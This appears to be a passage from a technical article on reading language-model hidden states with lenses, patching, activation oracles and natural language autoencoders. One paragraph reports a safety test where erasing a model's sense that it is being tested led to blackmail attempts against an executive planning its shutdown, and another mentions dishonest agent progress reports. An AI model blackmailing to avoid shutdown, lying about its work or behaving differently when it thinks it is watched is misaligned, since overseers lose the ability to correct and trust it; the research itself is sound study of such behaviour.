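Llama-2 showed the same pattern in both tasks at all three sizes, from 7 to 70 billion weights. During the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability. English then rose sharply and fell again, and Chinese overtook it near the end. For translation in the 70-billion-weight model, they divided the 80 layers into three phases:

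| Layers | Entropy of the lens's distribution | Leading language | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | None | About 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese | Rises to 30% |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, it would be about 15 bits, so the lens is close to guessing in the first half. Token energy measures how closely a hidden state $h$ lines up with the unembedding rows $u_v$, relative to how closely those rows line up with each other:

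$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}\cos^2(h,u_v)}{\frac{1}{V^2}\sum_{v,w}\cos^2(u_v,u_w)}$$

Low energy means most of the vector lies in directions that have little effect on the token scores. Later layers may still use those directions, but they barely change the logit lens's output.

Token energy stays low during the English phase, so Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers hold concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because Llama-2 saw so much English in training. On this view, English is a pivot in meaning more than in vocabulary, even though the model appears to translate "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into "花".

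Their reading is plausible because the softmax turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. A hidden state that represents the concept of a flower should give high scores to the word for it in every language. If "flower" scores 5 and "花" scores 4, the lens gives the English word 2.7 times the probability of the Chinese one. With a lead of three points, it would be 20 times. A state that only slightly favours English can therefore look wholly English.

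### Other models and other measurements

If the training data determines the language of the middle layers, models trained on different mixtures of languages should differ there. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 with a Llama-2 model adapted to Chinese and with Aya-23, which Cohere trained on a balanced mixture of languages. When translating from English to Chinese, Llama 3.1 favoured English tokens until the final layers, and the Chinese-adapted model favoured Chinese ones through most of its layers. In Aya-23, English was the strongest language between layers 20 and 27, but several others also had noticeable probability, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target.

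This example is harder to interpret than Wendler and colleagues' experiment, because the prompt contained both English and Chinese. Across 54 translation tasks, Trinley and colleagues found that the language of the answer affected the readings more than the language of the question did. Training also affects the readings. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), the top-ranked tokens in a model adapted to Japanese were mostly Japanese from the early layers onward, even for a question written in English.

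*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) combined the logit lens with patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. For translation from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, the lens gave Latin-script tokens a probability of about 0.50 up to layer 15, and 0.94 by layer 19. English function words such as "the" peaked at 0.47 in layer 22 and had almost vanished by layer 33. For translation into Russian, Cyrillic began to rise only at layer 24. Patching showed mostly the same onset layers, so the English phase isn't just an artefact of the lens. The study interprets this phase as a default towards English and other well-represented Latin-script languages, which the model later overrides if it needs a different script.

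The language that hidden states appear to be in also depends on the method used to read them. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, read the same hidden states with the logit lens, the tuned lens and a geometric probe. The probe models each language's hidden states as a cloud of points and finds the cloud that a new state most resembles. On questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave much more probability to English than the other two methods did. The tuned lens mostly indicated the language of the task, perhaps because of the training objective that Wendler and colleagues objected to. Bayazit and colleagues don't claim to know which method is right, because they have no independent way to determine a hidden state's language.

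Even two lenses of the same kind can give different words for the same hidden state. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same hidden states. For a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English-fitted lens ranked "London" first and the Chinese-fitted lens ranked "伦敦" ("London" in Chinese) first. These were Jacobian lenses, a more recent kind, but the results also differed for lenses closely related to the tuned lens. In Ministral-3-8B, the English-fitted and Chinese-fitted lenses gave different top tokens for 64 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the layer. When He and colleagues refitted a lens on different texts in the same language, the top token changed for only 1 to 10 per cent of prompts.

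They also broke down the scores of the top tokens into contributions from directions that many rows of the unembedding share. The same direction contributed the most to both "London" and "伦敦". At that layer of Qwen3.5-9B, the two lenses had the same leading direction for 75 per cent of prompts but the same top token for only 49 per cent. This fits the idea of a concept space fairly well. The hidden state seems to contain something about the city that either word can express, and the choice of word depends partly on the lens.

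### When an answer becomes readable

Researchers also use lenses to find how deep in the network a model settles on an answer. Curth and colleagues gave models short family stories that ended with a blank, such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", and varied how many relations the model had to combine. In every model, the logit lens began to favour family words around two thirds of the way through. Some larger models reached the right word several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. In the last few layers, the family words usually lost some of their probability. Phi-4-Reasoning got up to half of the ten-step stories right in the middle layers but only a tenth at the end, where it often predicted a blank line for the answer. Curth and colleagues suspect this was partly because they hadn't used the chat format the model was trained on.

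In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) found a more sudden change. They followed the scores of the letters A to D in multiple-choice questions. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the logit lens's accuracy in Qwen3-4B was 26 per cent, about chance, just before layer 25. It was 87 per cent at layer 25 and 86 per cent at the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the jump came at layer 18 on three of the four question sets and at layer 23 on the other. They conclude that the model essentially selects its answer at the layer where accuracy jumps.

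The lens alone can't establish that. A model might compute early on that the answer is "bank" but convert it to the letter C only at layer 25. The letters would score at chance until then, just as they would if the model had not yet computed the answer. Besides using the lens, Curth and colleagues patched hidden states from one version of a story into another. The patching showed that models used more layers to bring information together across positions as the stories got longer.

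### From readable words to the format claim

In its simplest form, the argument that lenses support the format claim is:

1. A lens turns the hidden states of middle layers into words.
2. It could do this only if those hidden states were organised around words.
3. Therefore, they are organised around words.

Lenses turn hidden states into words, but they do the same to any vector of the right length. The toy model's lens gives "the" a probability of 70 per cent for the vector (2, −3), which has nothing to do with "the cat". That is as high as the probability it gives "sat" for the real final vector. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied a lens to a vector that researchers add to hidden states to make a model catch more errors. The top tokens included "Nope" and "Wait", which are informative about the vector's effect but don't mean that the vector is a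 thought in words.

A better argument relies on which words come up. "Flower" is unlikely to rank first among 32,000 tokens by chance just when the prompt asks for a translation of "fleur", so the hidden state must contain something about flowers that the unembedding can pick out. But every transformer has to end with a vector that gives the right token a high score. The layers build that vector by addition, so part of it will often be in place well before the end. We should expect sensible words in the later layers even if most of the computation isn't organised around tokens.

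Words may also be the wrong units. As He et al. note, all the senses of "bug" share one row of the unembedding, so a lens that ranks "bug" first doesn't show whether the hidden state represents a software bug or an insect. The words for London in different languages have separate rows, though they mean the same thing.

The absence of a token from a lens's output is just as hard to interpret. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) caution that a model may rely on information that never appears among the top tokens, and that later layers may overwrite a token that does. One precaution is to test the lens on a vector that must contain the content in question. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) did this with a model that had a hidden behaviour involving poisonous fish. The lens showed ten related tokens in a vector that had to encode the behaviour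 and none in a vector from neutral prompts. The first result makes the second more informative, but the neutral vector might still contain the information in a form that the lens can't detect.

To find out whether the model uses a word that the lens returns, researchers have to change the hidden state. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a Llama model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When one of its hidden states at layer 20 is replaced with the one at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the model answers "Paris" instead. The lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the transplanted state. The experiment proves that this state contains enough information to change the answer, but not that the words returned by the lens cause the change, because the transplant also carries over everything else in the vector.

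A sound test of the format claim would change only the part of the hidden state that corresponds to a word. For instance, one could replace the "flower" part with a "snow" part and check that the model now writes the Chinese word for snow, and that an equally large change in a random direction doesn't have this effect. The result should also hold when the lens is refitted on text in another language. Kaplan and colleagues came close to this when they removed the feed-forward outputs that matched a country's name and compared the damage with that from random removals. But those names were already in the prompt, whereas "flower" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

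## The Jacobian lens and the words a model holds without saying them

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of almost exactly this kind in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The model answered 大 ("big"), but a lens applied to its middle layers also returned the English words "big" and "bigger". When the researchers swapped the parts of the hidden states that correspond to these words for those of "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long") instead.

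The Jacobian lens, which was used for this edit, has produced the best evidence so far that hidden states are organised around words. The same experiments also show how much of a hidden state is not organised this way.

### Measuring what a small change does

Suppose we nudge the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. The remaining layers pass the nudge on, so the final vectors at that position and at later ones shift too. For a small nudge the shift is proportional to it, and a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, describes the relationship. Each entry is the rate at which one number in a final vector changes with one number in the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues computed Jacobians on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each and averaged them over texts and positions:

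$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The lens multiplies a hidden state by this matrix and then applies the model's usual last step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

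After its attention step, the toy model has only one neuron left to apply. When the second number in the vector is larger than the first, the neuron is active and the Jacobian is the first matrix below. Otherwise the neuron adds nothing and the Jacobian is the identity. If the neuron is active in half of all contexts, the average is the third matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\-0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\-0.25&1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

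The logit lens would decode the hidden state (0.5, 1.5) directly. Multiplying that state by $J$ gives (0.75, 1.75), which is halfway between it and the true final vector, (1, 2). The Jacobian lens is an approximation because it uses the neuron's average behaviour rather than its behaviour in this text.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the use that the model is making of a concept with its general readiness to name it. Averaging over many prompts mostly leaves the general readiness. For example, in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a nudge towards the idea of a spider should raise the score of "8". In a text about bites or gardens it would raise other words, but in all these contexts there is a greater chance that the model will say "spider" at some point. Gurnee and colleagues call representations of this kind verbalisable, because the model could say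 the word even if it never does.

They compared the lens with its predecessors on six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts most reliably on all six. On one prompt it returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, whereas the tuned lens returned "red" from about 38 per cent of the way through the network. Wendler and colleagues had rejected the tuned lens for this fault. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but this is not a defect because its purpose is to find what comes before the answer.

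### One vector per token

Multiplying $W_U$ by $J_\ell$ gives a matrix with one row per token. Each row is that token's Jacobian-lens vector, the direction to move a hidden state to raise the token's score fastest, averaged over contexts. In the toy model, "the" has the unembedding row (1, 0) and the lens vector (0.75, 0.25).

Since unrestricted combinations of these vectors could make any hidden state, the J-space includes only combinations of a few, with no negative amounts:

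$$\left\{\sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i \;:\; c_i \ge 0,\; |S| = k\right\}$$

Here $v_i$ is the lens vector of token $i$, and $k$ is usually 25 or less. With $k = 1$, the toy model's J-space would be three rays from the origin, one for each token, and almost all of the plane would lie outside it. Gurnee and colleagues split a real hidden state by searching for the nearest point in the J-space. That point is the J-space component, and subtracting it from the hidden state leaves the remainder.

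The split is approximate. The lens vectors overlap, so several combinations may fit about equally well, and the search builds one greedily. For example, when a model was computing 21, the search sometimes returned 26, 29 or the fragment "twent" before returning the right number a few layers later.

### Swapping one word for another

To exchange one word for another, the researchers put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$ and compute

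$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

$V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which gives the amounts of the two vectors whose sum is closest to $h$. The function $\sigma$ swaps these amounts. A hidden state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" becomes one with 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and the part of the state at right angles to both vectors doesn't change. The researchers repeat the swap at every position over a range of layers and let the model continue.

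The model's answer to the prompt about the animal that spins webs changed from 8 to 6. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens returned "fight", the rhyme that would end the line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the edit changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

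Each of the 50 prompts had one unspoken intermediate step, which was replaced with another drawn at random from the same category. The answer implied by the replacement became the model's first choice in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These rates would mean less if the vector for "spider" happened to include some of the vector for "8". Swapping the animal and swapping the answer should then work at the same depth, but Gurnee and colleagues found that the animal swap takes effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network. The model therefore seems to use the intermediate step before it has an answer.

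A second doubt is whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the hidden state. To test this, they built vectors for concepts without using the lens. For naming tasks, they took the average hidden state just before the model replies to a request to talk about a concept, and subtracted the average for a hundred other concepts. For reasoning tasks, they averaged over prompts that imply the same intermediate concept in different ways. They then split each vector into its J-space component and its remainder, and made swaps with each part:

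| What they swapped | Naming: new item among the top five outputs | Reasoning: implied answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the naming vectors and 10 to 15 per cent in the reasoning vectors. For the last row, the researchers stopped later layers from writing the new concept back into the J-space, and most of the remainder's effect disappeared.

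The naming results partly follow from the method, since the lens finds vectors by their effect on the model's output. The reasoning results are better evidence, because the definition of the lens vector for "ant" doesn't mention legs, yet the later layers retrieved the number of legs an ant has.

### Where the swaps fail

If the later layers read a concept from one shared place, a single edit there should change the answers to many questions about it. Gurnee and colleagues made such an edit, replacing "France" with "China" while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answers for China. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that if the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed one answer at most.

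That reasoning works well for countries, where 42 of 48 swaps put the implied answer first. But only 76 of 192 swaps did so across countries, months, animals and number words, and none of the 48 number-word swaps did. Doubling the strength of the edit raised the total to 101. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept's lens vector was barely active. The experiment doesn't show whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them with vectors that don't line up with the tokens for those numbers.

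A longer calculation also gave a mixed result. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens returned 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, it also returned "doubled", and swapping this for "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) far more likely, and replacing 42 with 63 did the same for 70 (63 + 7), so the later layers correctly applied the remaining steps to the new number. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect. The model appears to do the first addition outside the J-space and then put the result into it.

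It is also unclear how much the English words in these readouts depend on the text used to fit the lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted to only ten texts outperformed the older lenses, and that restricting the kind of text didn't meaningfully improve the results. However, He and colleagues fitted Jacobian lenses to English and to Chinese text and usually got different top tokens for the same hidden state. The edit that turned 大 into 长 shows that the direction labelled "big" affects the answer, but that direction may not be specifically English, since a vector for the concept of bigness would also raise the score of the English word.

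### Words that never reach the page

Some of the words in the J-space have nothing to do with the text the model is writing. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens returned "orange" over a range of layers, along with "thinking" and "imagery". When the silent task was to work out 3² − 2, the copied sentence stayed the same, and the lens returned "nine" and, in slightly deeper layers, "seven".

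In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant that learns of an executive's affair and of the executive's plan to shut it down. While the model read the emails, the lens returned "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues erased the lens vectors for these and similar words, such as "simulation" and "benchmark". The share of runs in which the model said the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. In the large majority of runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds. The word labels predicted the effect of an edit on a long text with many possible outcomes, which is harder than predicting the number of legs on an ant.

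They also predicted that if a model reasons with representations of things it could say, then teaching it to answer differently when asked to reflect should change its behaviour when nobody asks. They trained Haiku 4.5 on replies to questions such as what the most honest next step would be, using only the replies as training targets. The test cases contained no such question. In each, an agent that had invented a software bug had to write a progress report. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Erasing the lens vectors of 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. In a second set of tests, which used role play, erasing such words undid only part of the improvement.

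### Information that bypasses the words

Line lengths show most clearly that a model can use information without putting it into the J-space. A model that continues a text with lines of even width has to keep track of how many characters it has written. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages of this sort with three different tasks, and in each case swapped any number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties:

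| Task | Numbers in the lens | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | The same |
| State the line length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The details come from one passage, but the pattern held across eleven. The model needs the line length for all three tasks, but it holds the number as a word only when it has to report it or use it in a further step, as in the third task, where it never writes the number down.

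A word can be present in the J-space and affect some of a model's answers without affecting others. The researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then named the language as French, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, and gave the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks.

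Either kind of representation can be strong while the other is weak. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, the word "python" rose steeply in the lens's ranking. The output of a probe that detects Python code from the rest of the hidden state hardly changed, although real Python code changed it a great deal. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly activated the probe for tense, while the word "past" stayed far down the ranking.

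These results count against a broad version of the format claim, that everything useful in a hidden state comes down to words. The character count and the tense of a sentence affect what the model writes, and the model seems to hold both in a form other than words. To see what else lies outside the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break hidden states down into a large set of recurring directions. Excluding directions that simply trigger the next token, at most about 15 per cent lined up with a small set of lens vectors. The others included directions for the loop variable in a countdown loop and for the first digit of a page range in a citation.

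### Removing the words altogether

Swaps test one concept at a time. To test the J-space as a whole, the researchers erased its main contents while the model ran. At each position in a chosen band of layers, they found the ten most active lens vectors and set the hidden state's component along each of them to zero. They left the vectors for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens in place, so that the model could still produce the expected next word.

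This changed the predicted next token much less on ordinary text than on the two-hop questions, where the version covering the most layers brought accuracy close to zero. Across a wider set of tasks, the model did about as well as before at multiple-choice questions, picking the odd one out, finding answers in a passage, classifying sentiment and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. It did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at analogies, deciphering a Caesar cipher, summarising, translating, writing sonnets, two-hop questions and TriviaQA quiz questions.

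Gurnee and colleagues interpret these results as a division between automatic processing, which runs without the J-space, and flexible reasoning, which needs it. The quiz questions fit this badly, since many of them only require a fact, and Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. Another division fits the results at least as well. The tasks that survived the erasure all let the model pick from given options or copy from the text, while those that suffered all required it to produce something the prompt didn't supply. The erasure may therefore have damaged the model's access to words it would soon need, as well as its reasoning, because sparing the most likely next tokens protects only the next step.

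The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are evidence against explaining everything that way. Writing out a solution takes far more words than giving only the answer, so a model with poor access to words should have found it harder. But the erasure hurt the model's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model that writes down an intermediate result no longer has to hold it in the J-space. That gives the written steps a real function, at least in this setting, but it doesn't show whether the text contains everything that determined the answer.

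### A small part with a large effect

The J-space makes up at most a tenth of the variance but can still change answers, perhaps partly because the next layer amplifies it. In the middle of the network, the feed-forward parts responded up to about ten times as strongly to a lens vector as to a random vector of the same length. The researchers fed in these vectors by themselves, so the amplification could differ in real text, where other information is also present.

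The J-space is informative only between roughly 38 and 92 per cent of the model's depth. After that range, the lens mostly returns the next token. Before it, the readouts are close to noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this reflects the model itself or a failure of the lens, which has to summarise more layers the earlier it starts. Work on Llama-2-7B makes the first explanation plausible, because Kaplan and colleagues could best tell words from nonwords about 40 per cent of the way through that model. If a model is still putting words together in the first third of its layers, there may be few finished words for the lens to find there.

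In the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors are typically active at each position, but they may not represent 25 separate ideas. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words and counted how many of them ranked among the lens's top 25 tokens. With unrelated words, about six of those already read were present at a time, and one or two in any single layer. With a list of animals, nearly all 80 were present after the first few, including animals the model hadn't reached yet. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words. The model seems to represent the category "animal" with the vectors of many animals at once, so "whale" can appear in the lens without the model representing a whale in particular.

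Anthropic published outside assessments along with the paper. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes the views of the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of how the brain shares information inspired the work. They, too, consider the figure of 25 inflated, because several tokens often describe facets of the same object or scene. They were struck by how "spiky" the readouts are, with a few tokens scoring very highly while the rest stay close together, and remark that one would expect this of a continuous system that emulates discrete symbols. An experiment with mixed input embeddings, in which the middle layers mostly settle on one of two words, also suggests such a system.

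On this attractive view, the model calculates with vectors throughout, but some of those vectors behave like words, which would explain why the swaps succeed even though the medium claim fails. The animal lists suggest some caution, because a symbol is normally either present or absent, whereas here dozens of word vectors together seem to stand for one category that has its own word. The commentaries also discuss whether any of this bears on consciousness, a question that Anthropic says the results leave open.

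The main experiments used Anthropic's own models, whose weights aren't public. But Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, contributed a commentary that includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Anthropic also released code for fitting the lens to other models, and independent groups have since built on it.

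### Concepts that have no token

The lens has one vector per token, so no single entry can name a concept that takes more than one token to write. When a model recognises a prompt injection, an attempt to slip instructions into the text it reads, the lens returns "prompt" and "injection" as separate entries. For blackmail, it returned the fragment "black". This would be a limit of the model if the J-space consisted of tokens, but it is a limit of the lens if the J-space consists of concepts, many of which happen to have a token.

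Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a "template lens". They had Claude write short passages that lead up to a word without using it, averaged the hidden states at the end of those passages, and corrected for what all words have in common. This gave them one vector for each of about 12,700 words, regardless of how many tokens a word has. On questions whose intermediate step was a word of one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens got much worse as the words got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Swaps followed the same pattern. When the question asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, replacing the template vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from Russian to German. Replacing the Jacobian-lens vector for "tch", the first token of Tchaikovsky, with the one for "beeth" did not produce this change.

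The template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, much as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its word list in advance. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) removes the need for a list. Its Concept Lens takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens as possible beginnings and has the model complete each one into a phrase, so that "black" might become "black hole". It then places each candidate phrase in a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember the concept and continues with a sentence about Paris. The hidden states over that sentence, minus their usual values, give a vector for the phrase. The method then ranks phrases and single tokens together by how well they match the original hidden state.

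Gong and colleagues tried this on 2,400 fill-in questions, using five open models with 8 to 70 billion weights. Their method placed the right intermediate concept among the top ten entries for 36.6 per cent of questions on average when it started from the Jacobian lens, and 54.5 per cent when it started from the R-lens, a related single-token lens, compared with 21.7 per cent for the template lens. Most misses occurred because the method didn't propose the right phrase. When the researchers added that phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80 to 99 per cent of questions, depending on the model and the starting lens. Swapping these phrase vectors also shifted the models' answers in the expected direction.

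The candidate phrases come partly from the prompt, so a sensible candidate is weak evidence of what the hidden state holds. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models guessed the whole phrase 89.9 per cent of the time. The ranking is better evidence because it depends on how well each phrase matches the hidden state, not on how likely the phrase was. A separate check supports the vectors themselves. Gong and colleagues split words such as "airport" into two tokens and compared the resulting vector with the Jacobian-lens vectors of 500 whole words. The closest match was the original word in at least 98 per cent of cases for every model, compared with at most 67 per cent for vectors built from the fragments' own lens vectors.

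These results extend what Kaplan and colleagues found about words that models assemble from pieces. A model can hold "black hole" or "Tchaikovsky" as a unit and use it in an intermediate step, though neither is in its vocabulary. The format claim therefore holds in a limited form. Part of each hidden state in the middle layers is organised around named concepts, and the model relies on that part when it has to report something or combine facts. These units aren't vocabulary tokens, though a token is often the most convenient label for one.

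Longer names may still not capture how ideas are related. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model has represented that spiders have eight legs or only has three related ideas active. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the J-space has some structure that a list of words can't capture. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, a model read two nearly identical puzzles, one of them contradictory, and answered "Noor is the youngest" to both. Their lens returned "youngest person" for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory one. The second phrase expresses a relation, but it doesn't identify which statements conflict.

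## Describing hidden states in full sentences

A sentence can express relations that a list of words leaves out, so several methods have a language model describe a hidden state in full sentences. They insert the hidden state into the model where a word's vector would normally go. But because the model can write any sentence, its description can also be guessed or made up.

### Putting a hidden state into a prompt

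Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, need no training. Both save the hidden state at the last token of a text and patch it into a second run, in which a model reads a different prompt (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*). Kaplan and colleagues did much the same when they had Llama-2 repeat a word from a single vector.

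Suppose a model reads "She moved to the United States" and we save the hidden state at "States" after layer 15. We then give a copy of the model the prompt "The currency of X is" and replace the vector at X with the saved one. The copy might continue with "dollar".

The hidden state only had to contain the country, not the dollar, because the copy could have retrieved the currency itself. The copy might not even have needed the hidden state, since the country is in the text. Li and colleagues tested this with six kinds of question, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Llama 3.1 8B answered 64 per cent correctly when it received only the original text and the question. A copy trained to answer questions about hidden states also scored 64 per cent. Patchscopes scored 38 per cent, although it had one attempt per layer and counted as correct if any of them contained the answer.

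Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the hidden states. On most question types, answers based on the reconstructed text were about as good as the trained copy's. These questions therefore can't show whether a method finds anything beyond the input. When the researchers used facts that the two models didn't share, the describing model often answered from its own knowledge.

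### Activation oracles

In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer a wide range of questions about hidden states. An oracle is a copy of the model under study with some additional training. Its prompt contains a layer number, a row of question marks as placeholders and a question in plain English. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds one hidden state $v_i$ to the vector $h_i$ at each placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

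$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

For a placeholder vector of (1, 0) and the toy model's hidden state of (1, 2), the result would be about (1.45, 0.89). The rescaling lets the oracle take vectors from any layer, differences between hidden states and, in principle, soft prompts.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions that the original model had received, for example "What is the assistant's tone?". Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the third kind, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose hidden states it received.

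In the harder tests, the oracle had to report information that was in neither the text nor its own training. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method based on the model's internals. They also trained models on biographies of invented people, then gave them only "My name is" and a name. When asked about details such as the person's favourite food, oracles for the open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent. Untrained copies of the open models were right about 5 per cent of the time.

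These scores are low, but they are better evidence that the oracle reads hidden states than its answers to the currency questions, because it had never learned these facts. Some of the failures may come from the models trained on the biographies, whose hidden states may not hold the facts robustly. Those models answered over 80 per cent of open questions correctly, but did little better than chance when asked about the same facts in yes-or-no form. A user would still find it hard to tell the oracle's right answers from its wrong ones, because it often answers even when its confidence is low.

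### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle learns mostly from questions whose answers researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) presents a method that doesn't need known answers. One model describes a hidden state in words, a second tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description, and the score depends on how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original.

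The first model, the verbaliser, is a full copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains an instruction to describe a vector and a placeholder token. The program replaces the placeholder's embedding with the hidden state, scaled to a fixed length. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in all. The second model, the reconstructor, is a copy that stops at the layer the hidden state came from. It receives only the description, and a learned matrix and offset convert its hidden state at the last token into an estimate of the original hidden state.

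With $z$ for a description, $R(z)$ for the estimate and $\bar h$ for the average hidden state, the loss and the share of variance recovered are

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}.$$

The share recovered would be 0 for a reconstructor that always guessed the average and 1 for one that produced a perfect copy. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the share would be 0.7.

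The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser outputs sampled tokens, which gradients can't pass through, so it learns by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each hidden state, and training favours the ones that let the reconstructor reproduce that state most closely.

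The loss doesn't require readable English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never received a middle-layer vector as input. So they first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be attending to at a given point in a text. A penalty then kept the verbaliser's writing close to this starting style. The share recovered was around 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

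### What the recovered share measures

The share of variance measures distance, and the parts of a vector that contribute most to distance need not affect the model most, as the J-space edits showed. The missing 20 to 40 per cent could therefore include much or very little of what the model uses.

The missing part may also be expressible in words. The share recovered grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so longer training might recover more, as might longer descriptions.

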